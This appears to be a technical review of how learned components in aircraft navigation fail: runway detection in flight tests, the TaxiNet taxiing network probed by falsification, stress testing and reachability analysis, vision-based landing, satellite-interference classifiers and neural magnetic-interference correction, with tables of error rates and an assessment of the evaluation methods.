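Light affected how soon the system found the runway. On the first approach in clear daylight, guidance began 1.9 nautical miles out. On the first evening approach to Sebastian, it began at about 1.4 nautical miles, and that distance shrank as the sun went down but stayed above 1 nautical mile. On the final landing, in light well below the system's stated limits, the detector found no runway at all. FAA pilots remarked that they could see the runway in the evening when the system could not detect it. The camera had a fixed aperture and a short maximum exposure, so its images were darker than the pilots' view, and the camera may be as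 much at fault as the network. Earlier in that flight, the system still provided guidance in strong sun glare.

While the aircraft was cruising between airports, the system also mistook a river for a runway and briefly tracked it. Two bridges across the river resembled the two ends of a runway.

The system produced no guidance on two of seven approaches to runways it had not been trained on, and its errors on still images of such runways were much worse than the flights suggest. The table shows errors in the height of the vanishing point in the image, measured at one stage of training, on images the network had not been trained on. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures, and AVweb summarised its performance as robust on both trained and untrained runways. These assessments are fair only for the trained runways.

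| Images | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile (pixels) | Errors within the stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.5 | 4.8 | 88% |
| Real, often a fraction of a second from a training image | 1.6 | 16.8 | 73% |
| New approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.0 | 15.9 | 81% |
| New approaches at Valkaria, Florida | 1.3 | 6.4 | 54% |
| New approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 6.2 | 52.8 | 23% |
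| Runways absent from training | 16.8 | 292.4 | 23% |

The network processes an image only 128 pixels wide, so an error of 292 pixels puts the vanishing point far outside it. The edges of a distant runway look almost parallel, so a slight error in their angle moves the point where they meet a long way. This is why some of the largest errors Balduzzi and colleagues found were on very distant runways.

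The median error was about ten times larger on new runways than on real images close to the training set. A developer who had tested only on synthetic images would have expected errors about thirty times smaller than those on new runways. The last column shows whether a navigation filter could rely on the network's estimated uncertainty. If the estimates were accurate, about 68% of errors would fall within them. On new runways only 23% did, so the errors grew without a matching increase in estimated uncertainty.

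Balduzzi and colleagues infer that the network had memorised some features of the training runways. They recommend more data from different runways, a simpler network or stronger artificial alterations of the training images. They also blurred parts of the picture one at a time to see which mattered. The output depended mostly on the runway's corners and edges and on the horizon, which is reassuring, but at Buochs the surroundings mattered more as the aircraft got closer.

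### Parallel runways

In both failed approaches at Vero Beach, the aircraft was heading for runway 12L, but a parallel runway came into view first. The detector reported more than one runway, so the system never identified the right one. Its uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance, which is safer than giving wrong guidance.

A mistake made with high confidence would be harder to notice. Suppose that two parallel runways have the same dimensions, and the system finds the left one in the image but takes the surveyed corners of the right one from the database. The corners fit perfectly because the shapes are identical, so checking them against one another would not reveal the error. The calculated position is wrong by exactly the distance between the runways, and guidance based on it leads to the wrong runway.

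If the runways differ in width, the calculated distance is also wrong. Balduzzi and colleagues list runway 12L at Vero Beach as 23 metres wide and 12R as 32 metres. A system that tracked 12R in the image but used the width of 12L would put the runway at 72% of its true distance, or about 2.2 km away when it was 3 km away. The calculated height would shrink by the same proportion, so the angle of descent would still look right.

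An image alone often does not show which runway the crew intends to use. About 64% of the LARD 2.0 images come from airports with parallel runways, and the *Mechanistic Interpretability* paper says that guessing the right one is impossible without more information. It added a small coloured square to the corner of each picture, red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre. The Daedalean system got the intended runway from the pilot or the flight plan. The detectors in *LARD 2.0* do not need this information because they only have to find runways, not identify them. These designs are sensible, but the published error figures assume that someone has already chosen the correct runway, so they do not measure how often a system would follow the wrong one.

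### Errors in labels and databases

Occasional labeling mistakes make a network look less accurate than it is. Balduzzi and colleagues examined the images with the largest errors and found some where the network was right and the human label was wrong. Their annotators spent about 20 seconds on each image, and a separate team checked a small random sample from each batch to decide whether to accept the batch.

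A consistent error is more dangerous because it can go unnoticed when the test labels share it. This problem arose in building LARD, because the public database that supplied the runway corners was usually a few metres out. Each image source also placed the same coordinates slightly differently. With the LARD 2.0 camera, a corner misplaced sideways by 3 metres is off by 2.7 pixels at a distance of 1 km, which is more than the corner network's median error.

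To correct the coordinates, the team placed a virtual camera directly above each runway threshold in each source. They labelled the threshold markings by hand in 500 of these pictures, trained a network to find them in the rest, and converted the results back into coordinates. This gave each source its own set of corners. Because a learned component helped to produce the labels, any consistent error in its output would also be in the test labels. *LARD 2.0* gives no figure for the accuracy of the corrected coordinates.

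A wrong runway width in the database made the Daedalean system read slightly low on the approach to Vero Beach 12R. Distance is proportional to width in the formula above, so for a 32-metre runway, a recorded width that is 1 metre too small makes the estimated distance about 3% too short, or 94 metres at 3 km. The descent angle stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS value because the height and distance estimates shrank together. The network may have processed the image perfectly, and retraining it would not have corrected the error.

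Gaps in the dataset produce errors that are harder to attribute. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of positions into 1,000 cells and found images in about 700 of them. Many of the empty cells are dangerous places to fly, such as a steep approach far off to one side, so real images are hard to obtain. The dataset also had too few images of bad weather and none of desert surroundings or runways more than 50 metres wide. When the team later analysed the network's errors statistically, they left out one runway because its errors were clearly biased, most likely for lack of training data, so their figures describe only the runways where the network performed better.

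### From single images to a whole approach

An error rate averaged over separate images gives little information about how the errors are distributed among landings. Suppose a detector misses the runway in 3% of images. If the misses are scattered, each approach has a few brief gaps, which the tracking software can bridge. But if the same 3% all occur at a few airports, about one approach in 33 might have no guidance from start to finish.

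Tests on the LARD 2.0 images cannot distinguish these cases because the images do not form a sequence. For each runway and image source, the dataset has ten random positions in each of three distance bands. An image with an unusual combination of roll and heading counts as much as one from a normal, steady approach. The scores also combine runways 7 pixels wide with runways more than 100 pixels wide, and LARD 2.0 leaves a breakdown by distance to future work. The LARD 2.0 software can already render recorded flight paths, so a test on complete approaches should be feasible.

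The Daedalean data do contain sequences, and they show that errors persist. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated that, for most of the network's outputs on the training approaches, two images must be about three seconds apart before their errors are effectively unrelated. At six images per second, that is 18 images. A 90-second approach contains 540 images but, by this measure, only about 30 independent readings. The filter that smooths the position treats each image's error as independent, and so do the simulations that the team used to predict its accuracy. The team acknowledges that both will be too optimistic unless the developers allow for the persistence.

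The measurements also stop before touchdown. *LARD 2.0* ends 280 metres before the threshold. The Daedalean prototype displayed guidance until touchdown, but the evaluation covers it only down to 0.3 nautical miles, about 560 metres. Some of the network's largest errors came from images closer than that, where the view changes quickly and the training set had few examples. A pilot flew every test approach, so a wrong estimate could not change the aircraft's path and, with it, what the camera recorded next.

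## What happens when a wrong estimate steers the aircraft?

In a closed loop, a network's output steers the aircraft and so affects what the camera records next. Closing the loop usually makes a component more critical. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel assign the same airport-sign-reading network DAL D if it only reads the signs out to a pilot, DAL C if it can also apply the brakes, and DAL B or A if it guides an aircraft that taxis by itself.

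Most closed-loop research concerns taxiing, and much of it uses TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its camera is on the right wing, and a hand-written controller converts the network's estimates of sideways distance and heading error into a steering angle. *SAVER* (2024), which presents software for testing neural networks by random sampling, gives the rule for a simulated Cessna 208B Caravan:

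φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the estimated distance to the right of the line in metres, θ the estimated heading error in degrees, and φ the steering angle in degrees. An aircraft 1 metre to the right of the line and parallel to it therefore steers 0.74 degrees to the left. Autonomous Centerline Tracking (ACT) is a closely related system with the same input and outputs. Several teams have trained their own versions of these networks, so a failure rate measured on one version does not apply to another.

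### Why accuracy on separate images is a poor guide

Suppose two networks both have an average absolute error of 2 metres when estimating sideways distance on a set of separate images. The first always estimates the aircraft's position 2 metres too far right, while the second alternates between 2 metres too far right and 2 metres too far left.

With the first network, the controller stops steering only when the estimated distance is zero, which happens when the aircraft is actually 2 metres left of the line. The aircraft settles there. A constant heading error of 3.4 degrees would have the same effect. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) report in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* that Boeing's main requirement is for TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the line. The first network therefore fails this requirement permanently. With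 the second network, at 30 images per second, the next command reverses each wrong one after a thirtieth of a second, so the aircraft hardly moves off the line.

A single error of 10 metres would be similarly harmless at that rate, although it would briefly turn the wheel 7.4 degrees too far. It would matter more in a system that takes one image per second, because an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second would roll 5 metres while following the bad command.

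A wrong estimate can also make the next one worse, because as the aircraft drifts, the camera's view may come to resemble the training images less. Testing on a set of separate images cannot detect this problem.

### Searching for runs that fail

Engineers use falsification to look for these failures. They state a safety requirement, then search for conditions under which the whole system violates it. Fremont and colleagues, from two University of California campuses and Boeing, did this for TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator. Boeing gave the university researchers the network without describing its training images, so they would not know its weaknesses in advance.

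Each run lasted 30 seconds. A program chose the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the clouds, the rain, and a starting point up to 8 metres and 30 degrees off the line. The aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the line and then had to stay there. This was physically possible from every starting point. In over 4,000 randomly chosen runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

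To find out why, the team plotted the results against each condition. TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. The aircraft also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where a crossing runway interrupts the painted markings.

At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. The team noticed that the aircraft's shadow appears in the camera image shortly after noon and is much fainter on cloudy days. They repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This is unusually good evidence that the shadow caused them, and it would be very hard to obtain on a real runway.

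The team then repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. All of them met the requirement, so the network, not the controller, had caused the failures.

Random runs are a slow way to find rare failures, so Fremont and colleagues used an adaptive search, which chooses new runs based on the results of earlier ones. They scored each run by how far it was from breaking the requirement or, if it failed, by how badly. After about 1,200 runs on a retrained version of the network, the search was choosing starts near the intersection, between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, 79% of the time, although it had been given no information about the airport.

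### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer applied it to their own taxiing network in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020). The network receives one image per second, shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The researchers first ran 400 ordinary simulations under four kinds of cloud, between 9 am and 3 pm. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was 0.29 metres from the centreline on average and never much more than 1 metre away, results that a developer might reasonably have accepted without testing further.

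The stress test adds a small disturbance to each image, lets the simulated aircraft move, and repeats this until the aircraft is more than 10 metres from the line or has travelled 200 metres. The researchers assigned each disturbance a probability from a bell curve they chose, so small disturbances count as more probable than large ones. A run's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, with a heavy penalty if the run ends without a failure. The penalty is smaller for runs that come closer to failing, which guides the search towards failures. The search algorithm builds a tree of possible sequences and mostly explores the branches that have scored best so far.

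Even a tiny image allows far too many disturbances to try them all, so the team used Marabou, a program that analyses neural networks mathematically. Given a limit on how much each pixel may change, Marabou finds the disturbance that pushes the rudder command furthest to the left or right. The search then only has to cover direction and strength.

When each pixel could change by at most 2.7% of the range from black to white, the search found no failure. At 2.8%, it steered the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. At 4%, a constant push to the left did so in 11 steps. At 3.5%, a constant push was not enough, so the search pushed the aircraft right and then sharply left, which made it swing across the line with enough sideways motion to leave the taxiway. No test on single images could find this failure, because it depends on the order of the errors. Random disturbances of the same strength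 never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres from the line, even when the team picked the most damaging of 5,000 at each step.

Dirt or glare would be very unlikely to produce the patterns that Marabou calculates, and which pattern counts as "most likely" depends on the chosen bell curve. Still, the failures pointed to a physical weakness. The aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, where the same small disturbance changed the steering much more than elsewhere. When the team repeated the sequence from different points along the taxiway, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed in a gap.

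Random noise can still make the system fail a stricter requirement. In *SAVER*, the simulated aircraft starts 5 metres off the line and must have at least a 90% probability of being within 1 metre of it after 100 metres of taxiing. The system failed this requirement when random noise corrupted every pixel of the shrunken images.

### Mapping failures with a statistical model

SYSAI, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, tries to map the conditions in which a system is safe instead of collecting individual failures. He, Yu and colleagues used it on ACT in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*. The tool runs the simulator under a few conditions and records the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline in each run. It then fits a statistical model that predicts this distance for untried conditions. It chooses the next run that would improve the model most,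 favouring conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe. It updates the model after each run and finally describes the boundary with simple geometric shapes that an engineer can read.

This suits problems with many interacting conditions, such as equipment faults. He and colleagues varied the brightness and contrast of the camera together, always starting the aircraft from the same place. In most of the failed runs, the aircraft veered left and ended up in the grass. The boundary between good and bad settings was curved, so separate limits on brightness and contrast would either allow some bad combinations or forbid some good ones. (In one failed run, the aircraft had simply run out of fuel. Counts of system failures include causes that have nothing to do with the network.)

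They also placed a black square, 10 pixels across, at different positions in the image to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. The square had little effect in most positions, but it sharply increased the distance from the line when it was near the horizon or the front wheel.

Time of day affected the success rate here too. The developers had trained this network on images from 9 am. The success rate was lower before then, stayed high until about 1 pm, and dropped sharply as part of the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. A run counted as a failure only if the aircraft strayed more than 40 feet (12 metres), far beyond Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement.

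However, the map is an estimate. The statistical model interpolates between the tested conditions and could easily smooth over a narrow problem, such as the gap between two dashes.

### Working backwards from the runway edge

Backward reachability takes a failure and computes which starting states lead to it. Here, a state is the aircraft's sideways position, distance along the runway and heading. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) applied this method to a public version of TaxiNet in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*.

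At Grant County International Airport, the aircraft has failed if it is 10 metres or more from the centreline, so its margin at any moment is 10 − |p|, where p is its true sideways distance from the centreline. The value of a starting state is the smallest margin the aircraft will have over the next ten seconds if TaxiNet steers. The starting state is unsafe if its value is zero or less.

Simulating ten seconds from every start would give these values directly, but the team estimated that a million runs would take about 70 days. The backward method instead starts at the runway edge and works inwards, counting a state as unsafe if the aircraft is already off the runway or if the next steering command takes it to an unsafe state. It needs the steering command for each state but not a full run from each one, so the team placed the virtual camera at about a million states, rendered an image at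 each, and recorded how TaxiNet would steer. The whole process took about 15 hours.

Chakraborty and Bansal had calculated the values on a grid in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022). Grids become unmanageable as the number of conditions grows, so the 2024 study used an additional neural network for each of five runways to approximate the values across three times of day and two kinds of cloud. This makes the method practical, but the map of failures comes from learned models that may have their own errors.

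Some starts were unsafe mainly because the aircraft was close to the edge and pointing outwards, with no room to turn back. Others were unsafe because TaxiNet misread the image. From one start in the morning, it mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the aircraft followed the marking off the runway. At night, the marking was too dark to mislead the network, and the aircraft taxied successfully from the same place. From another start, only the morning run succeeded, because the centreline was too dark at night. The unsafe region was also lopsided because the camera is on the right wing and has a better view of the centreline when the aircraft is to the left of it.

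Findings on shadows conflict. Fremont and colleagues and He and colleagues found that shadows caused many failures, but Chakraborty and colleagues found that the aircraft's evening shadow made little difference, and Julian and colleagues had no trouble in runs that continued until 3 pm. Both of the less affected networks use shrunken, averaged images, which may blur the edges of a shadow. Their training images may also have covered more conditions. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat shadows as a general weakness of vision-guided taxiing.

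The methods also miss different failures. The reachability study sampled 150 metres of each runway, so it would not have found an intersection more than a kilometre further on. Fremont and colleagues covered 2 kilometres but tested only separate runs, which could miss a small group of unsafe starting conditions.

### Do image errors identify the same failures?

Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether TaxiNet's errors on single images identify the starts from which the aircraft leaves the runway. They marked every image on which the error exceeded a threshold and compared the result with the map of unsafe starts. The two did not match. The aircraft recovered and taxied normally from one start with a large error, but left the runway from another with a small error. Changing the threshold did not fix the mismatch.

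Uncertainty estimates did not identify the failures reliably either. The team trained five versions of TaxiNet from different random initial weights and used disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty. However, all five agreed on the same wrong answer for some unsafe starts and disagreed for some safe ones near the middle of the runway. A second method, which flags images unlike those used to train the network, did better but still missed many unsafe starts on the left side.

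Under the steering rule, a 2-metre error towards the centre of the runway may be harmless when the aircraft has plenty of room, but a much smaller error near the edge may not be. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) argue similarly in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* that a monitor should forecast the aircraft's distance from the line instead of looking for wrong estimates.

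Accuracy on images is still worth measuring. When Fremont and colleagues gave the controller perfect estimates, every run that had failed now succeeded, so a sufficiently accurate network would have prevented those failures. But a developer cannot tell from the average error whether the remaining errors occur where they matter.

### Retraining and fallback control

Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on the same number of images but drew them from the full range of conditions in their tests. They also tried spreading the sampled conditions more evenly, and then giving more weight to the intersection and the beginning of the runway.

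| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra weight on problem areas | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The last version rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the team trained the network in the second row further with 20% more images. The success rate rose to 85% when the extra images covered general conditions, but fell to 73% when they showed only the intersection, where the network was already known to fail.

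Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a simple prototype not intended for deployment. The improvement may also apply to fewer situations than the table suggests, because the training images came from the same runway and range of conditions as the test runs.

Chakraborty and colleagues added images from unsafe starts at Grant County to the original training set and retrained the network. The unsafe region shrank by 20%. At a second airport, the new network was safer from some starts and less safe from others, and it still failed where another runway merged from the right, a layout the added images did not show.

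They also tried adding a fallback without changing the network. A second network, trained on images that the reachability map labelled safe or unsafe, flags images likely to lead the aircraft off the runway. The aircraft slows by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image. The share of unsafe starts fell from 25.75% to 14.83%, a relative reduction of 42%.

This gain is larger than the gain from retraining, but some of it may only be delay. At 25 images per second, the system would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second, while the reachability calculation covers only ten seconds. An aircraft that would have left the runway in the ninth second might now leave it in the eleventh. The flagging network also raises false alarms. On clear evenings at San Francisco, which was not in its training set, it caught nearly all the unsafe images but classified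 only 72% of all images correctly. Frequent unnecessary braking on a busy runway would itself be hazardous.

### Automatic landing

A wrong estimate can cause trouble in more ways during landing, because it affects height and speed as well as sideways position. Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, tested a system that lands a simulated twin-engined Beechcraft Baron at Ann Arbor. Its neural network only finds the runway in the image. Conventional software locates the runway's corners by matching the image against stored images, so the system can fail even if the network doesn't.

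The team set limits on forward, sideways and vertical speed, and on how far the aircraft may stray from the runway's extended centreline and from the normal descent path. They first gave the controller true positions and used a falsification program called Breach to add errors to one quantity at a time. Breach found no violation with sideways errors of up to 6.5 metres or distance errors of up to 15%, but it made only five attempts at each level, so these tolerances are rough. The camera's average errors were much smaller, at about 0.3 metres sideways and 4.4 metres in distance. Landings that began on the correct path stayed within all the limits.

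The results were different when the aircraft started off the path. The team tested a 21 by 21 grid of starting deviations, up to 10 metres sideways and 10 metres vertically. With true positions, the controller could recover from about 6 metres on one side to 7 on the other, and from 9 metres below the path to 8 above. With the camera, these ranges shrank to 4 and 6 metres sideways, and 7 below and 6 above. If both regions are treated as rectangles, the second is about 40% smaller. Errors that were individually well within tolerance therefore still greatly reduced the range of deviations from which the system could recover. One likely reason is that the camera gets several quantities wrong at once, while Breach disturbed them separately.

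In the worst failures, which were typical of a closed loop, the aircraft swung so severely that the runway left the image and the system had nothing from which to estimate its position. A set of images that all contain a runway would never include this case.

Most of the other violations involved sideways or vertical speed and were less serious than missing the runway. Shoouri and colleagues checked their limits against recordings of two real flights, one by an airliner and one by a light aircraft. Both broke the forward speed limit at some point, so breaking a limit does not necessarily make a landing unsafe. The tests did not include wind, which would probably have reduced the margins further.

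### Simulators and real aircraft

All of these failures occurred in a simulator, and the main objection is that a real camera on a real runway might behave differently. Researchers chose simulators largely for practical reasons. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) cites the high cost of operating a real aircraft, and it would also be unsafe to let one run off a runway several hundred times.

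The objection is strongest against the failure rates, which depend on the mix of conditions that the researchers chose. An airport's real mix would be different. A simulator can also leave conditions out. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane drew no rain below a setting of about 25%, so they could not test light rain. The objection is weaker against the causes of failure, because low light, shadows, interrupted markings and misleading side lines all exist at real airports. In the FAA and Daedalean landing project, real dusk also caused trouble, and errors were far larger on new runways than on synthetic images. Simulated tests may therefore be as likely to be too optimistic as too pessimistic.

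Learned components have steered real aircraft on the ground. Airbus's ATTOL project carried out an automatic taxi, take-off and landing in June 2020, according to Georgia Tech's *The June test of the Wayfinder software was first-ever automated taxi* (2020). Panagiotis Tsiotras says in the article that the trial showed for the first time that learned components can work inside safety-critical control loops. Boeing has since tested automated taxiing at Moffett Field in California on a Cessna Caravan, the same type used in the TaxiNet simulations. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that the system is based on machine learning and that the work is part of a project with EASA. NASA says the aircraft followed digital instructions from air traffic control to the runway without further pilot input.

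These demonstrations show that such systems can work outside simulation. They are weak evidence about how often the systems fail, because a few runs on chosen days could succeed even if the failure rate were high in other conditions. TaxiNet would have looked reliable if tested only in the late morning. Boeing (2025) was still analysing its data to determine whether everything had worked as designed, and its chief engineer for the tests called them a stepping stone to more realistic and complex airports.

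Newer research has improved the methods more than the realism of the tests. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a simulated version of the taxiing task. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) trains a taxiing controller in X-Plane, and its physical experiment uses a miniature racing car. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) aims at proofs about such controllers. It replaces the simulator with a learned model of what the camera would record, which adds a further approximation.

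The shadow problem would be a sensible first test of how well the simulator predicts failures on a real aircraft. A team could taxi a Caravan down the same runway on a clear morning, a clear afternoon and a cloudy afternoon, with a pilot ready to take over, and compare the network's estimates with precise satellite positions. If the errors grew only on the clear afternoon, and pushed the aircraft to the same side as in the simulator, the team would have much better reason to trust the simulator about other failures that are too dangerous to try.

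## How do learned satellite, magnetic and map-matching systems fail?

Away from the airport, an aircraft has no runway or painted line to measure from. The learned components proposed for use there check satellite signals, clean up magnetic readings or match pictures of the ground to stored imagery.

Published results for learned satellite, magnetic and map-matching systems depend heavily on how researchers divided their recordings between training and testing. A flight recording changes little from one second to the next. If researchers cut it into short pieces and assign them at random, nearly every test piece has a close neighbour in the training set, so a model can score well by memorising the recording. A stricter test uses whole flights, aircraft or places absent from the training data.

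### Detecting interference with satellite signals

Satellite signals are very weak when they reach an aircraft. A jammer masks them with noise, while a spoofer transmits counterfeit signals that lead the receiver to calculate a false position. For each satellite, a receiver reports the carrier-to-noise ratio, the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Jamming affects the whole antenna, so all the ratios should fall by about the same amount. *Towards Simple Machine Learning Baselines for GNSS RFI Detection* (Ivanov, Wilson and Scaramuzza, 2025) cites a laboratory test in which every ratio dropped by 5 decibels when the interference began. (GNSS stands for global navigation satellite system and RFI for radio frequency interference.) When a helicopter banks, by contrast, some ratios fall and others rise, because the antenna tilts away from some satellites and towards others.

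Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation service, has a conventional detection method based on this difference. The method corrects the ratios for the helicopter's attitude and other known effects, then looks for periods when their average falls but their spread stays the same. A learned classifier takes the ratios, attitude and speed as inputs and learns the pattern from labelled flights.

Ivanov and colleagues trained such classifiers on 34,482 flights by 17 Swiss military and rescue helicopters and tested them on 7,888 flights by three others. Their simple models use ten statistics for each signal, such as its mean and maximum. They compared these models with seven others that are more complex, mostly deep neural networks.

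| Model | Share of its alarms that matched the labels | Share of labelled interference found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51% | 48% | 88% |
| Combined decision trees | 74% | 38% | 91% |
| Best of the seven complex models | 69% | 29% | 90% |
| Always answering "no interference" | No alarms | 0% | 88% |

The headline accuracy of 91% overstates how well the models detect interference, because only 964 of the test flights are labelled as having it. The decision trees missed about 600 of these flights and raised about 130 false alarms. Logistic regression found the most interference, although its overall accuracy was no better than that of a program that never raises an alarm.

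Testing on different helicopters is a strength of this study, but the labels are a weakness. Skyguide's conventional method labelled both the training and test flights, so the scores mostly measure agreement with that method. A classifier that copied all of its mistakes would get a perfect score, and some of the 600 misses may be errors in the labels. Only two test flights came from trials with live jamming, and the published scores combine them with the rest. Each flight has a single label and statistics that summarise the whole recording, which lasts 28 minutes on average, but a crew would need a warning within seconds.

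These classifiers typically fail when interference differs from their training recordings. Heublein, Feigl and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating ML Robustness in GNSS Interference Classification, Characterization & Localization*, using an indoor hall with a signal generator at one end and an antenna at the other. A neural network classified spectrograms, which show signal strength at each frequency over time, as containing one of six types of interference or none. It was right 99.88% of the time when the test signals had the same characteristics, such as bandwidth, as the training signals. When the characteristics differed, its accuracy fell to 96.15%. Its accuracy at classifying the interference's power fell much further, from 86.42% to 55.96%.

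The team also placed walls that absorb radio waves between the generator and the antenna. In some arrangements missing from the training data, the network identified the type of interference less than 40% of the time. The team attributes this to the walls absorbing the signal completely. An aircraft far from a jammer would also receive a weak signal, so this failure could matter in flight.

GNSS interference classifiers can fail at sites they weren't trained on. Heublein, Raichur and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification*, recorded signals beside two German motorways and in indoor halls. Networks trained and tested on the same motorway's recordings reached 99.9% accuracy, but for one motorway only 55 of the 39,370 test snapshots show interference, so always answering "none" would score 99.86%. Networks trained indoors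 were ineffective on the motorways, and one trained on all the recordings reached about 91%. The same interference also produced different patterns through different antennas, so replacing an aircraft's antenna might confuse a classifier as much as a new kind of jammer would.

The 2024 study claims that a network trained indoors can accurately classify interference outdoors where there are no reflections, but it does not show those results. The motorway results are stronger evidence because the team published them, and they suggest that developers should not rely on indoor training alone.

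Simple rules have problems too. In one indoor test, stronger interference reduced the number of visible Galileo satellites but increased the number of visible GPS satellites, so counting satellites would be an unreliable check. In the motorway tests, a phone in a car with an active jammer kept reporting the same position while the car drove on.

Spoofing is a different problem because counterfeit signals can be strong and clear. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) proposes a conventional geometric check. Real signals arrive from many directions, so tilting the antenna changes each one differently, while counterfeit signals from a single transmitter all change together. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) trains neural networks to detect spoofing, but on simulated attacks. Good results in simulation will carry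 over to real attacks only if the designers correctly guessed how an attacker would behave. Real attacks are hard to record because the law prohibits interfering with satellite signals.

The evidence on aircraft is therefore limited. The Swiss study uses real flights but has almost no confirmed jamming. All the recordings in the German studies, including those of confirmed jamming, were made on the ground.

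### Removing the aircraft's own magnetic field

Magnetic navigation relies on a crustal signal of tens to hundreds of nanoteslas (nT), typically 10 to 100 times weaker than the interference around it (Hager, Nebendahl and colleagues, 2026, *Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation with Neural-Network-Augmented Online Calibration*). Survey aircraft keep the sensor away from the metal by mounting it on a wingtip or a boom behind the tail. This is difficult on commercial aircraft for structural and regulatory reasons, so the sensor has to sit inside the airframe.

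The conventional correction is the Tolles-Lawson model of 1950. It describes the aircraft's field **B**ₐ as a sum of three parts:

**B**ₐ = **p** + M**B**ₑ + C(d**B**ₑ/dt)

Here **B**ₑ is the Earth's field along the aircraft's axes. The vector **p** is the permanent magnetism of the airframe. The matrix M describes the magnetism that the Earth's field induces in the metal, and C describes the field from electric currents in the metal when the aircraft turns. Engineers usually find the coefficients by flying a set of manoeuvres and fitting the model to the readings.

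The model assumes a rigid aircraft whose magnetic field changes only as it manoeuvres. It does not account for a pump switching on, a control surface moving or a passenger picking up a laptop. Learned models are meant to capture the remaining interference.

Hager and colleagues, from Airbus and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, keep the Tolles-Lawson model and add a very small neural network, with about five neurons in its hidden layer, making both part of the navigation filter. The filter predicts each magnetic reading by adding the corrections from the model and the network to the map value at the estimated position. It then uses the difference between prediction and measurement to adjust the position, the Tolles-Lawson coefficients and the network's weights together. The network therefore learns during the flight, which makes it "learning AI" in the FAA's terms, unlike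 the frozen components described so far.

The team tested the filter on an 87-minute flight from the MagNav Challenge, a public set of recordings. With inertial sensors alone, the position estimate was 422 metres off by the end. The table gives the typical (root mean square) horizontal error over the flight for four magnetometers. The last column shows results for an earlier design by Gnadt, which needed a calibration flight and 12 hours of flight data for training.

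| Magnetometer | Average aircraft interference | Error when learning in flight | Error when trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,250 nT | 51 m | Not given |
| 3 | 1,150 nT | 42 m | 32 m |
| 4 | 250 nT | 37 m | 37 m |
| 5 | 100 nT | 14 m | 18 m |

With magnetometer 2, the Tolles-Lawson model alone gave an error of 107 metres, and adding the network roughly halved it. These figures are for a "cold start", in which the filter begins the flight with no information about the aircraft's magnetic field. The test is fair in that the filter has not learned from the flight in advance. However, the filter needs 50 to 100 km to settle, during which the aircraft would need another source of position.

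The team also tried a "warm start", meant to imitate an aircraft that begins with values saved from its last flight. But they took the starting values from a cold-start run on the same flight, so the filter had already learned from the data used to test it. Even with this advantage, the error fell only slightly, from 51 to 48 metres. Saved values might help even less on a different flight with different equipment running.

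The main worry is a change in the aircraft's equipment or electrical load. If the crustal field changes by 20 nT per kilometre along the route, a new load that adds 10 nT to every reading makes the reading match a place on the map half a kilometre away. A sudden jump would conflict with the inertial sensors, and after the first ten minutes the filter discards readings too far from its prediction. A gradual change, such as equipment warming up, is harder to catch because it can resemble the slow inertial drift that the map is supposed to correct. An average error over a whole flight does not show how the filter would react to either kind of change.

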